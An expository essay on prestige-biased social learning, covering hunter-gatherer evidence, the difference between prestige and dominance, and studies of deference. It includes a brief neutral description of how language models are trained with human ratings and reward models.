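# Prestige-biased learning: how people acquire values from those they admire, and what plays that part in AI training

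## How people choose whom to learn from

Prestige-biased learning is the tendency to learn from people whom others respect. The idea belongs to cultural evolution, a field that treats the passing of skills, beliefs and customs from person to person as an evolutionary process. *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001), the fullest statement of the idea, argues that people attend and defer to those with unusual skill, and that newcomers use that deference to decide whom to copy. Much of the research since has dealt with skills and practical choices, and it is less clear whether people also take their values from those they admire. A similar question arises in artificial intelligence, where developers shape a system's conduct with selected text and human ratings, and nobody obviously plays the part of the admired person.

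### A novice among hunters

Suppose a young man in a foraging society wants to learn to hunt. His camp has several experienced hunters, and he would do well to learn from the best. He can see what each man carries home, but he can learn very little about a hunter's skill from one day's catch.

McElreath and Koster (2013), in *Using Multilevel Models to Estimate Variation in Foraging Returns*, analysed 14,358 hunts by 147 men of the Aché, a people of eastern Paraguay. On 52% of those hunts the man brought back nothing. The rest yielded between 0.04 and 191 kilograms of meat. The best hunters, in their thirties or forties, still failed about 30% of the time, while average hunters failed about half the time even at their best. This difference in skill is large but hard to see. If a man of each kind makes ten independent trips, the average hunter will have at least as many successes as the best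 hunter roughly one time in four. A novice's task is harder still, because he has to tell several good hunters apart. McElreath and Koster also found nearly twice as much variation in the odds of failure between days as between hunters of the same age.

Kim Hill and Keith Kintigh, who published the Aché records, calculated that an observer would have to keep count for 260 days to estimate one Aché man's average daily return to within 20%. For the !Kung of southern Africa, who get meat on fewer than 27% of hunting days, it would take more than 600 hunting days. *A Noisy Signal* (Stibbard-Hawkes, Attenborough and Marlowe, 2018) reports both figures. Judging a hunter's skill is even harder among the Hadza of northern Tanzania. A Hadza hunter kills large game once every one to three months, and he makes most of his trips alone, so often nobody sees how he hunts.

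People in such camps nevertheless largely agree about who hunts well. Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues asked Hadza men and women to rank photographs of hunters they had recently lived with, from best to worst. They then split the 67 usable rankings at random into two halves, 10,000 times, and compared the orders the halves produced. The correlation averaged 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A newcomer who asks around, or who notices whom the others watch, can therefore get a fairly consistent answer long before his own tally is reliable. That consistency doesn't show that the answer is right. Dan Sperber, in a comment on *Success or Prestige?* (2009), a Cognition and Culture blog post about Hill and Kintigh's paper, pointed out that some diviners also have a reputation for succeeding more reliably than others.

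In the same discussion, Olivier Morin questioned whether a novice has to choose anyone to learn from. He argued that hunting skills are often common knowledge, so a learner can pick things up from everyone around him and keep what works. Christophe Heintz added that a learner may come to understand why one technique is better than another, and then no longer need reputation as a guide. Both objections count against the idea that a pupil selects one master and copies him in everything. Sperber replied that the theory doesn't require this, only a tendency to copy some people more than others that is strong enough to matter across a whole population.

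### Selective copying

Social learning means learning from what other people do or say instead of by one's own trial and error. *Social Learning Strategies*, by Kendal, Boogert and colleagues, also includes learning from things people make, such as an arrow left in camp. Copying saves time and avoids danger, but the copied information may be out of date. *Formalising prestige bias* (Nakata, Masumi and Toya, 2024) cites Rogers's theoretical result that people who copy at random do not necessarily end up better off than people who work things out alone. Learners generally have to be selective to benefit from copying.

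Part of that selectivity is deciding when to copy. Kendal and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged whether two pictures showed the same shape from different angles. They chose to look at other people's answers more often when the pair was hard. The novice hunter, who knows little and whose mistakes have serious consequences, is in much the same position.

A hunter deciding which arrowhead to copy can go by three things. He may judge the arrowhead itself, choosing a broad head because it looks as if it will cut deeper or because he has seen that design bring animals down. He may choose the design that most men carry. Or he may choose the design that one particular hunter uses, whatever its merits. Chellappoo (2020), in *Rethinking prestige bias*, calls these content bias, frequency-dependent bias and model bias, respectively. "Bias" here means a tilt in what people pick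 up and doesn't imply error. "Model" means the person whom a learner copies, not a language model.

Conformity, the best-known frequency-dependent bias, has a stricter meaning in this field than in ordinary speech. Suppose 60% of the hunters use barbed points. A novice who copies a hunter at random has a 60% chance of adopting a barbed point. He is a conformist only if his chance is higher than 60%. Random copying leaves the proportions unchanged on average, while conformity makes the common design more common.

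Researchers disagree about how to classify conformity. Nakata and colleagues group it with the biases towards traits, because the learner selects a behaviour and not a person. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) puts it among the biases that depend on who is acting. The disagreement depends partly on whether learners count acts or people. Kendal and colleagues report that children and chimpanzees preferred an action they had seen three individuals perform over one they had seen a single individual perform three times, which suggests that they count people.

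### Success, prestige and conformity

These tendencies are easiest to tell apart by what a learner must know to act on each. For success bias, he needs to know how much meat each man brought home, over enough days to be a reliable guide. For prestige bias, he needs to know how the camp regards each man, which he can gather from the respect, attention or imitation that others give. Conformity requires the least knowledge, since he only has to count the arrows of each kind in camp and doesn't need to know who is a good hunter.

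Nakata and colleagues give a more familiar example of prestige bias. A student who doesn't study economics has to choose between two economics textbooks, one by a famous Nobel laureate and the other by someone unknown. The student cannot judge the economics, so they will probably choose the laureate's book.

Papers use these terms differently. In *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, Kunst and Mesoudi (2024) use "payoff bias" to mean copying successful people, while Kendal and colleagues reserve it for copying an act because the act itself brings benefits. Kunst and Mesoudi also describe prestige bias as copying famous individuals. That is convenient shorthand, but people can be famous without being respected, and a learner who goes by attention alone could mistake a notorious person for an admired one.

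Prestige bias and conformity are most alike when the learner copies whoever most other people copy. Nakata and colleagues describe this as conformity in the choice of a person. The two still lead to different behaviour in at least one case. If the hunter whom everyone imitates has just begun to use an arrowhead that nobody else in camp carries, a conformist ignores it because it is rare, while a learner with a prestige bias is inclined to take it up because of who is using it.

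Researchers also disagree about how much the word "bias" implies. Kendal and colleagues use their terms for rules that learners follow, perhaps unknowingly, and leave open whether those rules come from evolution, experience or culture. Chellappoo thinks prestige bias has to mean more than this to explain anything. Someone who simply works out who could help them reach a goal will often pick the same teacher as a prestige-biased learner. In her view, the theory is useful only if people favour the prestigious in ways that such reasoning does not explain.

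### Prestige, dominance and the signs of each

Prestige is high standing that others grant voluntarily, out of respect or admiration, while dominance is high standing gained by force or threat. People yield to both, so the difference is easy to miss from outside. According to Jiménez and Mesoudi's *Prestige-biased social learning* (2019), people yield to dominant individuals out of fear, and to prestigious ones because they admire them and want to learn from them or share in other benefits they can provide. Henrich and Gil-White call what prestigious people receive "freely conferred deference", meaning attention, help, praise or compliance that nobody has forced.

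Dominance and prestige also differ in how people behave towards the person at the top. As Chellappoo summarises the theory, subordinates avoid a dominant individual when they can, but seek out a prestigious one and spend long periods watching him. The prestigious individual may be modest, even self-deprecating. Most human hierarchies mix the two, and a camp's best hunter may also be a man whom others are afraid to oppose. Chellappoo finds this description of prestigious people too loose to serve as a definition, since many people today are confident, unaggressive and in charge of their own time but have no prestige. She suggests that the way others behave around prestigious people may distinguish them more than their own manner does.

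Learners have to detect prestige from cues, which Jiménez and Mesoudi divide into two sorts. First-order cues are a person's own signs of competence, such as age, confidence, generosity, wealth, clothing or a professional title. Second-order cues are the ways other people treat that person, such as watching, copying or helping them, or trying to be near them.

First-order cues are quick to read but depend heavily on the setting. Jiménez and Mesoudi note that a suit may earn a man respect in much of society but not in the punk scene, where a multicoloured Mohawk works better. Some first-order cues, such as confidence, are also easy to fake. Generosity is harder to fake because it requires having something to give away, such as meat. A title is hard to classify, because it attaches to the person but is conferred by an institution. Second-order cues are harder to fake, since a pretender would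 have to win over many other people, and they change as opinion changes. However, they are only as reliable as the crowd's judgement.

### What "following" can mean

Suppose the novice has now attached himself to one hunter. "Following" the hunter could mean any of four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Someone may obey a hunter who tells him to carry a carcass, even if he thinks the order is foolish. Fear can produce this obedience as easily as respect can.

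Someone who admires a hunter may believe what the hunter tells him, even about subjects other than hunting. Kendal and colleagues describe Fijian villagers who trust a successful yam grower's advice about medicinal plants, although growing yams gives him no obvious authority on that subject.

In an example that Jiménez and Mesoudi take from Henrich and Gil-White's theory, a learner copies everything about a successful hunter, including the magic charm he wears, because the learner cannot tell which habits make the hunter successful. The learner may imitate these habits with or without any idea of what they are for.

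Or the novice may adopt one of the hunter's values, a lasting standard for what is worth wanting or doing. If he comes to believe that a hunter ought to share his catch, he will share when the older man is away, and he will apply the same standard to a windfall the older man never mentioned. Acting this way in new situations and without an audience distinguishes holding a value from merely complying.

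Learning a skill from someone and adopting his values can each happen without the other. The novice can copy the hunter's way of drawing a bow while thinking him a miser, or share his ideal of generosity while distrusting everything he says about tracking. Preferences fall somewhere between skills and values. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe an experiment by Chudek and colleagues in which three- and four-year-olds tended to share the preferences of an adult whom others had been watching, such as a preference for one of two foods. Sharing a preference goes further than copying a movement, but liking one food more than another gives little guidance about other choices. Much of the other research that Jiménez and Mesoudi review measured which arrowheads people copied, which faces they found attractive or which quotations they liked. Those studies provide evidence about imitation and taste, and an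 argument about values needs further evidence.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers that takes in text and produces a continuation. Developers usually train it in stages. First they adjust the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of writing, nearly all of it by people. In the process it picks up a great deal about the world and about how people write. Derex and colleagues note that language models, when asked to summarise stories, favour many of the same kinds of material that people do, such as the negative over the positive. This is a similarity in content bias, and it leaves open whether the models give any weight to who is speaking. Next the developers train the network to imitate example answers, written by people or by other language models, so that it replies to a request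 instead of merely continuing the text. Then they adjust it towards answers that score well. Human raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Because people cannot rate every answer, developers often train a second network, the reward model, on those comparisons to predict which answer raters would prefer. The language model then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model's numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely.

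## Why people defer to the skilled without being forced

People who defer to a hunter give up time or goods when they carry his gear, give way to him in an argument or bring him a present. If he is dangerous, they defer because yielding harms them less than a beating would. If nobody has made a threat, an evolutionary explanation has to identify some other benefit that outweighs what they give up.

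Henrich and Gil-White argue in *The evolution of prestige* that people defer to the skilled in return for knowledge, which they call the "information goods" theory. Henrich, Chudek and Boyd (2015), in *The Big Man Mechanism*, illustrate it with the anthropologist Radcliffe-Brown's account of the Andaman Islands. He described younger men attaching themselves to older men known for their skill in hunting and war, their generosity and their good temper. The younger men brought presents, helped with work such as cutting a canoe, and joined the older man's turtle hunts. According to the information goods theory, they gave presents and labour in exchange for a place on the hunt, where they could watch an expert. But a party led by a good hunter probably also caught more turtle, so the larger catch could also explain their behaviour.

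Part of the theory comes from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). They described "indirect bias", in which a learner uses one trait of a person, such as success, to decide whether to copy that person's other traits. Henrich and Gil-White added that learners offer deference in exchange for the chance to copy, and that onlookers can use this deference to choose whom to copy.

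### From ranking to prestige

Henrich and colleagues set the theory out in three evolutionary steps, the first of which is ranking. As human ancestors became better at picking up the details of what others did, it mattered more whom they watched. Natural selection therefore favoured people who could tell better models from worse ones and who cared about the difference. At this stage, learners judged models for themselves, using signs such as success or health.

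Ranking led to competition, because novices who agree about who hunts best all want to be near the same man. Those who made themselves welcome would have spent more time with him and learned more, so selection would have favoured a desire to please highly ranked people. A novice could help with the man's projects, give way to him in conversation, praise him in public or bring gifts. He might do these things simply because he admired the hunter and enjoyed his company, without calculating what he would gain.

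Chellappoo describes the outcome as a kind of market in which experts also compete for learners, because learners bring benefits. An expert who is pleasant company attracts more learners. Henrich and Gil-White use this to explain why some prestigious people act modestly, sometimes even bowing deeply.

Once such deference was common, newcomers who couldn't yet judge a shot or read a track could use it to decide whom to copy. Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012) explain that this cue works because learners spend time around their more skilful peers, avoid the less skilful, or do both. Using deference as a cue in this way is prestige bias, and it depends on somebody in the camp still judging hunters by their hunting. Otherwise, the pattern of deference carries no information about skill.

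### What the theory takes for granted

Four conditions have to hold for this sequence to work. People must differ in skill, or it would hardly matter whom a learner watched. Skill must be hard to judge, or newcomers would not need other people's deference as a guide. Learning must require time near the expert. And the expert must be able to turn learners away, or learners would not have to defer to gain access.

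Aché hunters differ in skill, but many useful skills are ones that nearly everybody has. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe how Jenu Kuruba men in South India learn to collect wild honey. Most said they had learned to climb trees at six to nine years old, to make a smoky torch at ten to fifteen, and to cut the combs at sixteen to twenty-one. They learned mostly from fathers, brothers and older kin, but successful collectors and co-workers became more important as they grew up. That order makes sense if relatives can teach the basics with little effort and deferring to an expert is worthwhile only for what relatives don't know. It also means the theory covers a smaller part of learning than the hunting example suggests.

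The difficulty of judging skill also varies. Anyone can see a good yam harvest, but knowledge of medicinal plants leaves much less evidence. Custom can hide skill further. Henrich and colleagues report that hunters in the Kalahari share arrowheads, and a kill belongs to the arrowhead's owner rather than to the man who shot the animal. A newcomer who judged hunters by the meat they owned would be badly misled. But if even people who had lived with a hunter for years misjudged him, their deference would mislead the newcomer too. So the theory works best where skill is hard for a stranger to judge and much easier for established members of the group. It is uncertain whether standing follows skill in real communities, and Jiménez and Mesoudi found the field studies too few and too indirect to settle the question.

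Hunting clearly meets the condition about access. A hunter's success may depend on how he makes his bow, tracks and approaches an animal, and even sleeps, and a novice learns little about any of this from a carcass. A learner can gain other knowledge without meeting the expert, for example by examining and copying an arrowhead while its maker is away. Chellappoo points out that prestige bias supposedly arose partly because people learn too little from objects like this. Someone who can learn enough from the object has no reason to court its maker.

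Experts also can't always refuse access. A Hadza hunter who usually goes out alone can easily decline company, but a gardener working in view of the village can't stop people from watching. Close relatives gain when a child does well, so they have reason to teach even if they get no deference in return. Jiménez and Mesoudi cite research in Fijian villages on the foods that women avoid while pregnant or breastfeeding. The women learned these rules mainly from older female relatives, but almost a quarter said they had also learned from respected "wise women". If people defer in exchange for access, deference should matter mostly when they learn from someone outside the family.

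There is little direct evidence that people defer to the skilled in exchange for the chance to learn from them. In four-person student research groups, members who thought they had little expertise gave more help and commitment to those they regarded as experts, and groups with more of this exchange performed better. This fits the theory, but the students had a joint project to finish, so they may have wanted the expert's work more than the expert's knowledge. Jiménez and Mesoudi knew of no study that had directly examined how learners manage to stay close to prestigious people.

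They also point out a problem with the idea that people defer to experts in exchange for chances to learn. If many people defer to the same expert, each has only a small chance of learning from him. Suppose the best hunter can take two companions on a trip and has ten young followers. If he takes them in turn, each goes on one trip in five. A lesser hunter with two followers takes both every time. Even if a trip with the best hunter teaches twice as much, after ten trips each of his followers has learned only as much as four trips with the lesser hunter would have taught him, while the lesser hunter's own followers have been on ten.

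One reply is that cultural information is what Zeng, Cheng and Henrich (2022), in *Dominance in Humans*, call a non-rival good, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. This helps when an expert can teach many people at once, as when telling stories at the fire. It helps much less with stalking an animal, where a crowd of pupils would scare off the prey. The other reply is that learners can go elsewhere. In Chellappoo's version of the theory, a newcomer who finds it too hard to learn from the best expert may settle for someone less prestigious. The objection doesn't defeat the theory, but it complicates the last step, because a crowd around a hunter is both evidence that he is good and a reason to learn from somebody else. A learner who considered only the evidence of quality would often end up at the back of the crowd.

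### Why learners copy in bundles

A novice who has gained access to an expert still doesn't know what to copy. Henrich and colleagues imagine a girl who hopes to become a great hunter and watches the best one in her community. He sets out early, eats a lot of carrots, says a quick prayer before he releases an arrow, puts charcoal on his face and adds a third feather to his arrows. Any of these habits might help him.

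She could experiment to find out which habits matter, but five habits that she can keep or drop make 32 combinations, and she would need many hunts with each to average out luck. Copying everything is much easier. Prayer and charcoal take almost no effort, whereas leaving out the one habit that matters could mean less meat for years. So the theory predicts that learners will copy their chosen models broadly, in "bundles", and will pick up many useless habits along the way. Henrich and colleagues allow that she may copy the feather more readily than the carrots, because its connection with hunting is easier to see.

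They also make the stronger claim that learners who copied only what they understood would lose out to those who copied more. Cassava shows why this might be true. Some varieties contain dangerous amounts of cyanide, and Chellappoo recounts Henrich's description of how South American communities remove it over several days. The cassava stops tasting bitter before it is safe, so a cook might reasonably skip the later steps. Because the poisoning is slow, she would harm her family without realizing that skipping them was the cause. Henrich uses the case to argue for conformity, but the same reasoning supports copying one good cook's whole method.

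Copying in bundles matters for values. If the girl copies the hunter this broadly, she may also copy how he shares meat, whether or not sharing has anything to do with his success. The argument doesn't establish that she would also adopt his reasons for sharing.

Chellappoo doubts that people in modern societies copy an admired person's traits as a bundle. Many people admired Stephen Hawking, but very few besides physicists would have wanted to copy his ideas or behaviour. Fans of the American footballer Odell Beckham Jr. may copy his style without trying to play like him. If they couldn't tell which of his habits led to success, they would be expected to copy his training as well as his clothes. One could answer that these fans don't copy his training because they don't want to be footballers. But that would mean people copy what suits their own goals, which is close to the alternative Chellappoo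 prefers.

In Cognition and Culture's *Do we bend it like Beckham?*, Morin makes a related point. A man who buys the razor that the footballer David Beckham advertises may think Beckham knows about razors, or he may be responding to Beckham's general success. According to Morin, defenders of the theory treat skill, success and prestige as continuous and see little point in separating them. He cites McElreath's example of a farmer who copies another after seeing a new crop give far better yields. The copier has good reason to plant the crop whoever grows it, so his choice is poor evidence that the other farmer's standing influenced him.

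The Fijian villagers' willingness to learn about medicinal plants from a good yam grower is evidence for a weaker form of bundling. Henrich and colleagues report that villagers who regarded someone as the best yam grower were seven times as willing to learn from that person about yams, and two to three times as willing to learn from them about fishing and medicinal plants. The latter figure held even after the researchers allowed for how much the villagers thought the person knew about those subjects. Jiménez and Mesoudi offer another explanation for why influence spreads across subjects, which is that intelligence or perseverance can make the same person good at several things. A villager who expected this would have a sensible reason to ask the yam grower about fish.

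### Payment for benefits of any kind

Besides teaching, a good hunter can supply meat, and a well-connected man can introduce people to his friends. In *Social Status*, an essay on his blog Melting Asphalt, Kevin Simler explains the perks people freely give to those with prestige without reference to learning. Drawing on the biologist Amotz Zahavi's work on birds called babblers, he treats prestige as a kind of credit for the good an individual has done for others. People show respect to someone who helps his friends and allies because they would like to be among them.

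The broadest test of this idea is *Psychological foundations of human status allocation* (Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss, 2020). It used ratings by 2,751 people in 14 countries of how 240 traits, actions and events would affect a man's or woman's standing among their peers. These included being physically strong, being unreliable and doing work for charity. A separate group of 515 Americans judged what each item revealed about a person's ability and willingness to benefit others and to harm them.

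Benefits predicted standing far better than costs did. With the other ratings held constant, an item that scored one standard deviation higher on ability or willingness to benefit others scored between 0.28 and 0.60 standard deviations higher on standing. For the ability to impose costs, the increase was 0.11 for men and 0.06 for women, and the figure for women was not distinguishable from zero. Willingness to impose costs had no reliable effect for either sex. Together, the four ratings accounted for 90% of the variation in standing.

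None of those ratings measured whether others could learn from the person, yet Durkee and colleagues could use them to predict standing very well. That is a problem for the view that people defer only in exchange for information. It does not show that information is unimportant, because useful knowledge is itself a benefit and the raters could have counted it as one. The study also measured people's beliefs about what raises someone's standing, not actual deference. Some researchers now define prestige in terms of benefits more broadly. Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025), in *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*, describe it as freely conferred deference that typically follows a person's ability to confer benefits.

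### Fear and group pressure

Durkee and colleagues concluded from a survey that dominance adds little to a person's status unless it also benefits others. Zeng and colleagues, who include Henrich, dispute this. They cite follow-up research that found the survey's wording for status called prestige to mind, and some translations used words for "reputation" or even "prestige" itself. Such wording makes prestige look important. The ratings of benefits and costs also overlapped so much that their separate effects were hard to estimate, although dominance and prestige are usually unrelated in studies of real groups. When researchers reanalysed the data to deal with the overlap, they found that dominance had an important effect, but a smaller one than prestige.

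Zeng and colleagues also cite a study of German children aged eight to eleven, in which pairs of children played with a single attractive toy. Some children got more time with it by helping or giving advice, and others did equally well by pushing, grabbing and insulting. They also cite a survey of ethnographic records, in which coercive authority contributed to leadership in 59% of the traditional societies covered. Finally, they reanalysed 46 studies of fertility in 33 non-industrial societies and found that physically formidable men had more surviving children, though the association was weaker than for good hunters. This result is less direct evidence, because a large, strong man may be useful to his neighbours without threatening them.

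All this is good evidence that intimidation still works, but it doesn't explain why people defer willingly. It is therefore more a reason to check whether deference is voluntary than a challenge to the information-goods theory. Checking can be difficult because people sometimes want a formidable leader. *Rebels with a cause?* reports that people generally dislike dominant individuals but become readier to accept them as leaders during economic uncertainty or conflict with another group. *Dominance meets competence* (2026) argues more broadly that groups grant leadership to dominant people when the situation makes dominance useful, for example when the group has resources to defend. A follower in that position may defer out of both fear and gratitude.

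In *Prestige As Mob-Enforced Dominance*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson denies that people grant prestige as freely as these theories suppose. He thinks the local mob punishes people who don't show others the respect it considers due. An academic reviewer who praised only the work he privately liked might not be asked to review again, and a conference host suffers for leaving out the speakers the audience expects. Hanson adds that organisations have told him they don't object to him themselves but can't invite him because of what others say.

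If Hanson is right, the last step of the information-goods theory is doubtful. In that step, a newcomer treats each admirer as someone who has judged the expert, but ten people who defer because they fear one another's disapproval may have formed only one judgement between them, or none. But Hanson's examples come from professional settings where careers depend on an audience, and they explain how a group maintains someone's prestige better than how that person gained it.

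Skilled hunters among Kalahari foragers receive some deference even though their bands discourage displays of rank. According to Henrich and colleagues, a band deliberately insults the meat a hunter brings in to keep him from growing proud, and a man who has had more than a couple of successes in a row takes time off to avoid envy. Skilled hunters still lead hunting parties informally, and their opinions count for somewhat more in discussion.

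### Why learners imitate as well as defer

Henrich and colleagues accept that people can gain prestige by offering other things, such as a large circle of friends, but they argue against rival accounts that only a desire for information explains imitation. Someone who wants a share of a man's meat has reason to help him and flatter him, but no obvious reason to hold a bow as he does. A wish for friends or favours also wouldn't explain why young children use signs of prestige to decide whom to imitate, or why people ask skilled athletes for advice on many subjects. Chellappoo largely concedes this, agreeing that theories based on tangible goods may struggle to explain why people copy the behaviour and opinions of the prestigious, and why they keep deferring to someone who no longer produces anything to exchange.

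The reply depends on evidence that people copy the prestigious. Jiménez and Mesoudi note that the ethnographic record gives little support for this, though earlier anthropologists took little interest in social learning and may not have recorded such copying. Followers who adopt a leader's manner of speech may also be flattering the leader or showing loyalty, in which case they would have no reason to keep it up when nobody is listening. Since imitation in private pleases no one, it would be better evidence that people copy to learn.

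Even then, people don't need a special bias to want information. Chellappoo compares the Fijian women with an imaginary pregnant woman in Cambridge, who asks her mother and her family doctor what to avoid, reads the health service's website and gives up soft cheeses such as brie. Much like the Fijian women, she has learned from a relative and from respected experts, and ordinary reasoning about who is likely to know is enough to explain what she did.

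People can defer to the same person for different reasons. Henrich and colleagues describe this among the "Big Men" of Melanesia, leaders who hold no inherited office and whose main following rarely exceeds 80 people. A Big Man's inner circle consists of kin and of followers drawn by his skill or knowledge. Around them are people who care little for what he knows but want the benefits his following can provide, and further out are people who comply because he can now threaten them. A newcomer who counted everyone who deferred to him would be including people who act from self-interest or fear as well as those who admire him.

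## Who receives voluntary deference, and whether skill explains it

A newcomer who copies the people his camp respects is trusting that those people are skilled. To check whether real groups respect skilled people, researchers first have to distinguish respect from fear.

### Respect and fear among strangers

Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013), in *Two Ways to the Top*, divided 191 students at the University of British Columbia into 36 single-sex groups of strangers. Working alone, each student ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon. Each group then had 20 minutes to agree on one ranking, and every member would receive $5 if it scored well. Afterwards the students rated one another on a seven-point scale. Eight statements such as "I respect and admire him/her" measured prestige, and eight such as "I am afraid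 of him/her" measured dominance.

How much a group respected a student (prestige) was unrelated to how much it feared them (dominance), with a correlation of 0.01. Both ratings correlated with how influential the other students thought the student was (0.68 for dominance and 0.57 for prestige). Two research assistants who watched recordings of the discussions without knowing the hypotheses also saw more influence in students whose groups had rated them as dominant (0.57) or prestigious (0.38). Students liked prestigious group members much more than others (0.73), but dominance was almost unrelated to liking (−0.06).

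Some of this agreement comes from overlap between the questions. A student who has just written that she admires someone will probably also write that he "had high status", which was one of the three statements measuring influence. Cheng and colleagues therefore added a measure that didn't depend on anybody's opinion. They added up the differences between each student's private ranking of the 15 items and the group's final ranking. If a student had put oxygen tanks first and the group put them third, the difference was two. A small total meant the group had ended up close to the student's own view.

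Prestige and dominance each had a correlation of only 0.17 with this behavioural measure. Together, the two ratings accounted for 84% of the variation in perceived influence but only 12% of the variation in the behavioural measure. Cheng and colleagues point out that people resist overturning a decision they have already made in private. Also, a student who shared the majority's view from the start would look influential on this measure without having persuaded anyone. The students who seemed to lead probably did get their way more often, but by much less than their groups believed.

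Dominance ratings were also low here. The average was 2.3 out of 7, and a student one standard deviation above average scored about 3.2, still below the midpoint of the scale. The students could do each other little harm in a 20-minute exercise, so the dominant ones were probably more pushy than frightening.

In a second study, 59 other students wore eye trackers while they watched two minutes of film showing three members of one group. Viewers had looked at a person about 2.1 seconds longer for each extra point of dominance they gave that person, and 1.9 seconds longer for each extra point of prestige, after adjusting for how long the person spoke and where they sat. Attention is a second-order cue of prestige, but these viewers looked longer at pushy people as well as respected ones.

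### As people get to know one another

Fear might give someone influence over strangers at first and then lose its effect. Redhead, Cheng and colleagues followed 263 students in 66 project groups at a North American university for a 16-week semester in *On the dynamics of social hierarchy*. The project counted for 30% of their course grade. In weeks 2, 6, 10 and 16, the students rated their teammates' prestige, dominance and rank, where rank meant how much each teammate influenced the group and asserted themselves in it.

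In week 2, rank was associated with both prestige (0.32) and dominance (0.20). Over the following weeks, students who gained prestige tended to rise in rank afterwards (estimated effect 0.33, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.66). The estimate for dominance was 0.12 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.38). This gives no clear evidence that dominance continued to help students rise, but the interval includes an effect as large as the one estimated for prestige.

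The effect of rank on later prestige was much larger, at 1.10. Students who had come to lead their groups were more respected later. Redhead and colleagues suggest that people notice whom their teammates defer to and start deferring to the same people. Leading a project also gives someone more chances to show ability, and the study had no ability test that could separate these explanations. Either way, a high position can bring respect as well as result from it, so a newcomer can't assume that a respected leader rose through skill.

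### Respect and fear in four Colombian communities

Student groups break up at the end of term. Daniel Redhead, who led the student study, later worked with a different team in four rural communities in Colombia, where people may have the same neighbours for life. They asked 496 people which of their neighbours they considered prestigious, dominant, trustworthy or frightening, and who their friends were. The participants also chose which neighbours to give coins to, whose coins to take, and whose coins to reduce at a cost to themselves. The neighbours could not find out who had made these choices.

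These choices are useful evidence about voluntary deference because they were anonymous, and nobody can win favour with a gift the recipient can't trace. In all four communities, people were more likely to give coins to neighbours they thought prestigious and less likely to take coins from them or punish them.

Neighbours both supported and opposed dominant people. In three communities, participants were somewhat more likely to give coins to a neighbour they saw as dominant and to name him as a friend. In the smallest community, with 45 participants, they were less likely to do either. But in all four, participants were also more likely to fear and distrust a neighbour they saw as dominant, and to pay to reduce his coins. Redhead and colleagues think that part of a community supports a dominant person for what he can provide, perhaps because he holds some local authority, while others try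 to bring him down. On balance, people with a reputation for dominance earned less from their neighbours' choices, and those with a reputation for prestige earned more. The evidence on punishment is the most limited, because participants paid to reduce a neighbour's coins in fewer than one in a hundred possible cases.

People also tended to receive coins from the neighbours they considered prestigious. This link was much weaker for neighbours they considered dominant, and absent in the smallest community. Prestigious people in these communities therefore tended to give as well as receive, as one would expect if people respect those who benefit them. But the researchers didn't measure skill, so their results can't show whether knowledge was among the benefits.

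### Respect and quiz scores in Cornwall

Brand and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*, compared how much group members were respected with how much they knew. They recruited 30 groups of five from existing sports clubs, chess clubs, bands, businesses and volunteer groups in Cornwall, England. Each person answered 40 two-choice questions alone, such as whether a camel weighs 48 or 480 kilograms. The group then discussed the same questions for ten minutes and agreed on its answers. Next, members voted in secret for one of the others to answer a bonus round on their behalf, with £500 for the group whose representative did best. Before learning who had won the vote, they rated one another on the scales Cheng and colleagues had used.

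As in Canada, prestige and dominance ratings were each associated with influence in the discussion, but not with each other. People who had scored well on the quiz had no more prestige than people who had scored badly, but they got more votes, although nobody had seen the scores. Prestige ratings did not predict the vote. Ten minutes of talk had been enough for people to work out who knew most, and they voted accordingly when money was at stake. But women got fewer votes than men although their scores were no different, a result Brand and Mesoudi had not predicted.

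Brand and Mesoudi offer two explanations for the lack of a link between quiz scores and prestige. Respect may be specific to an activity, so the best player in a chess club may be respected for playing well but not for knowing how much a camel weighs. Or respect in an established group may change too slowly for one quiz to affect it. People whom other members had already named as influential, such as a team captain, scored higher on both prestige and dominance. Those whom others had said they wanted to learn from scored higher on prestige alone, which supports the connection between respect and learning.

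The analysis also made a link between quiz score and respect harder to find, because it compared people whose groups had rated them equally influential and likeable. If knowing the answers made someone influential in the discussion, and the group respected that person for it, the comparison would have removed much of the effect.

The vote is less of a problem for the theory than it seems. The theory predicts that people will rely on prestige when they can't easily judge skill, and people in Cornwall could. A harder test would involve a skill that takes longer to judge, such as hunting.

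### Hunters, healers and wise women

The Hadza provide some of the best evidence that reputation follows skill. Earlier researchers had measured a Hadza man's hunting ability indirectly, by weighing the food he brought home or interviewing people about him. Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues tested men on abilities that hunters need and compared the results with how their campmates ranked them. Jiménez and Mesoudi report that men with better reputations were better shots, could pull a bow harder and knew more about animal calls, but did not have sharper eyesight. Reputation rose with age and later fell, as test performance did. If the Hadza simply respected their elders, reputation would not have fallen.

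Strength is easy to see, so some men may have ranked highly because they looked strong. That explanation works less well for knowledge of animal calls. More importantly, the Hadza were ranking men as hunters, so their rankings show that a hunting reputation is a reasonable guide to ability but don't show how much deference a good hunter receives.

Research among the Tsimane, a people of the Bolivian Amazon, addresses more directly whether skill explains deference, but its results seem to conflict. Reyes-García and colleagues asked villagers to list the important men in their village and give reasons. They found no association between the number of nominations a man received for his personal qualities and his knowledge of medicinal plants. Von Rueden and colleagues found a strong association between a man's hunting ability and respect, meaning how much others thought he deserved admiration.

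The difference probably comes largely from how the questions were worded. "Important" suggests holding office, and 72% of the nominations in the first study went to men with formal positions. Only 12.5% were for personal qualities and 2.5% for knowledge, so the nominations are a weak measure of prestige. Respect is much closer to what Henrich and Gil-White mean by prestige.

The test of plant knowledge was also doubtful. The researchers asked whether each of 15 plants had medicinal uses and counted the most common answer as correct. A healer who knew of a real use unknown to most villagers would have lost a mark for it. Jiménez and Mesoudi also point out that the most common answer may be wrong. The lack of an association is therefore weak evidence that the Tsimane don't respect knowledge.

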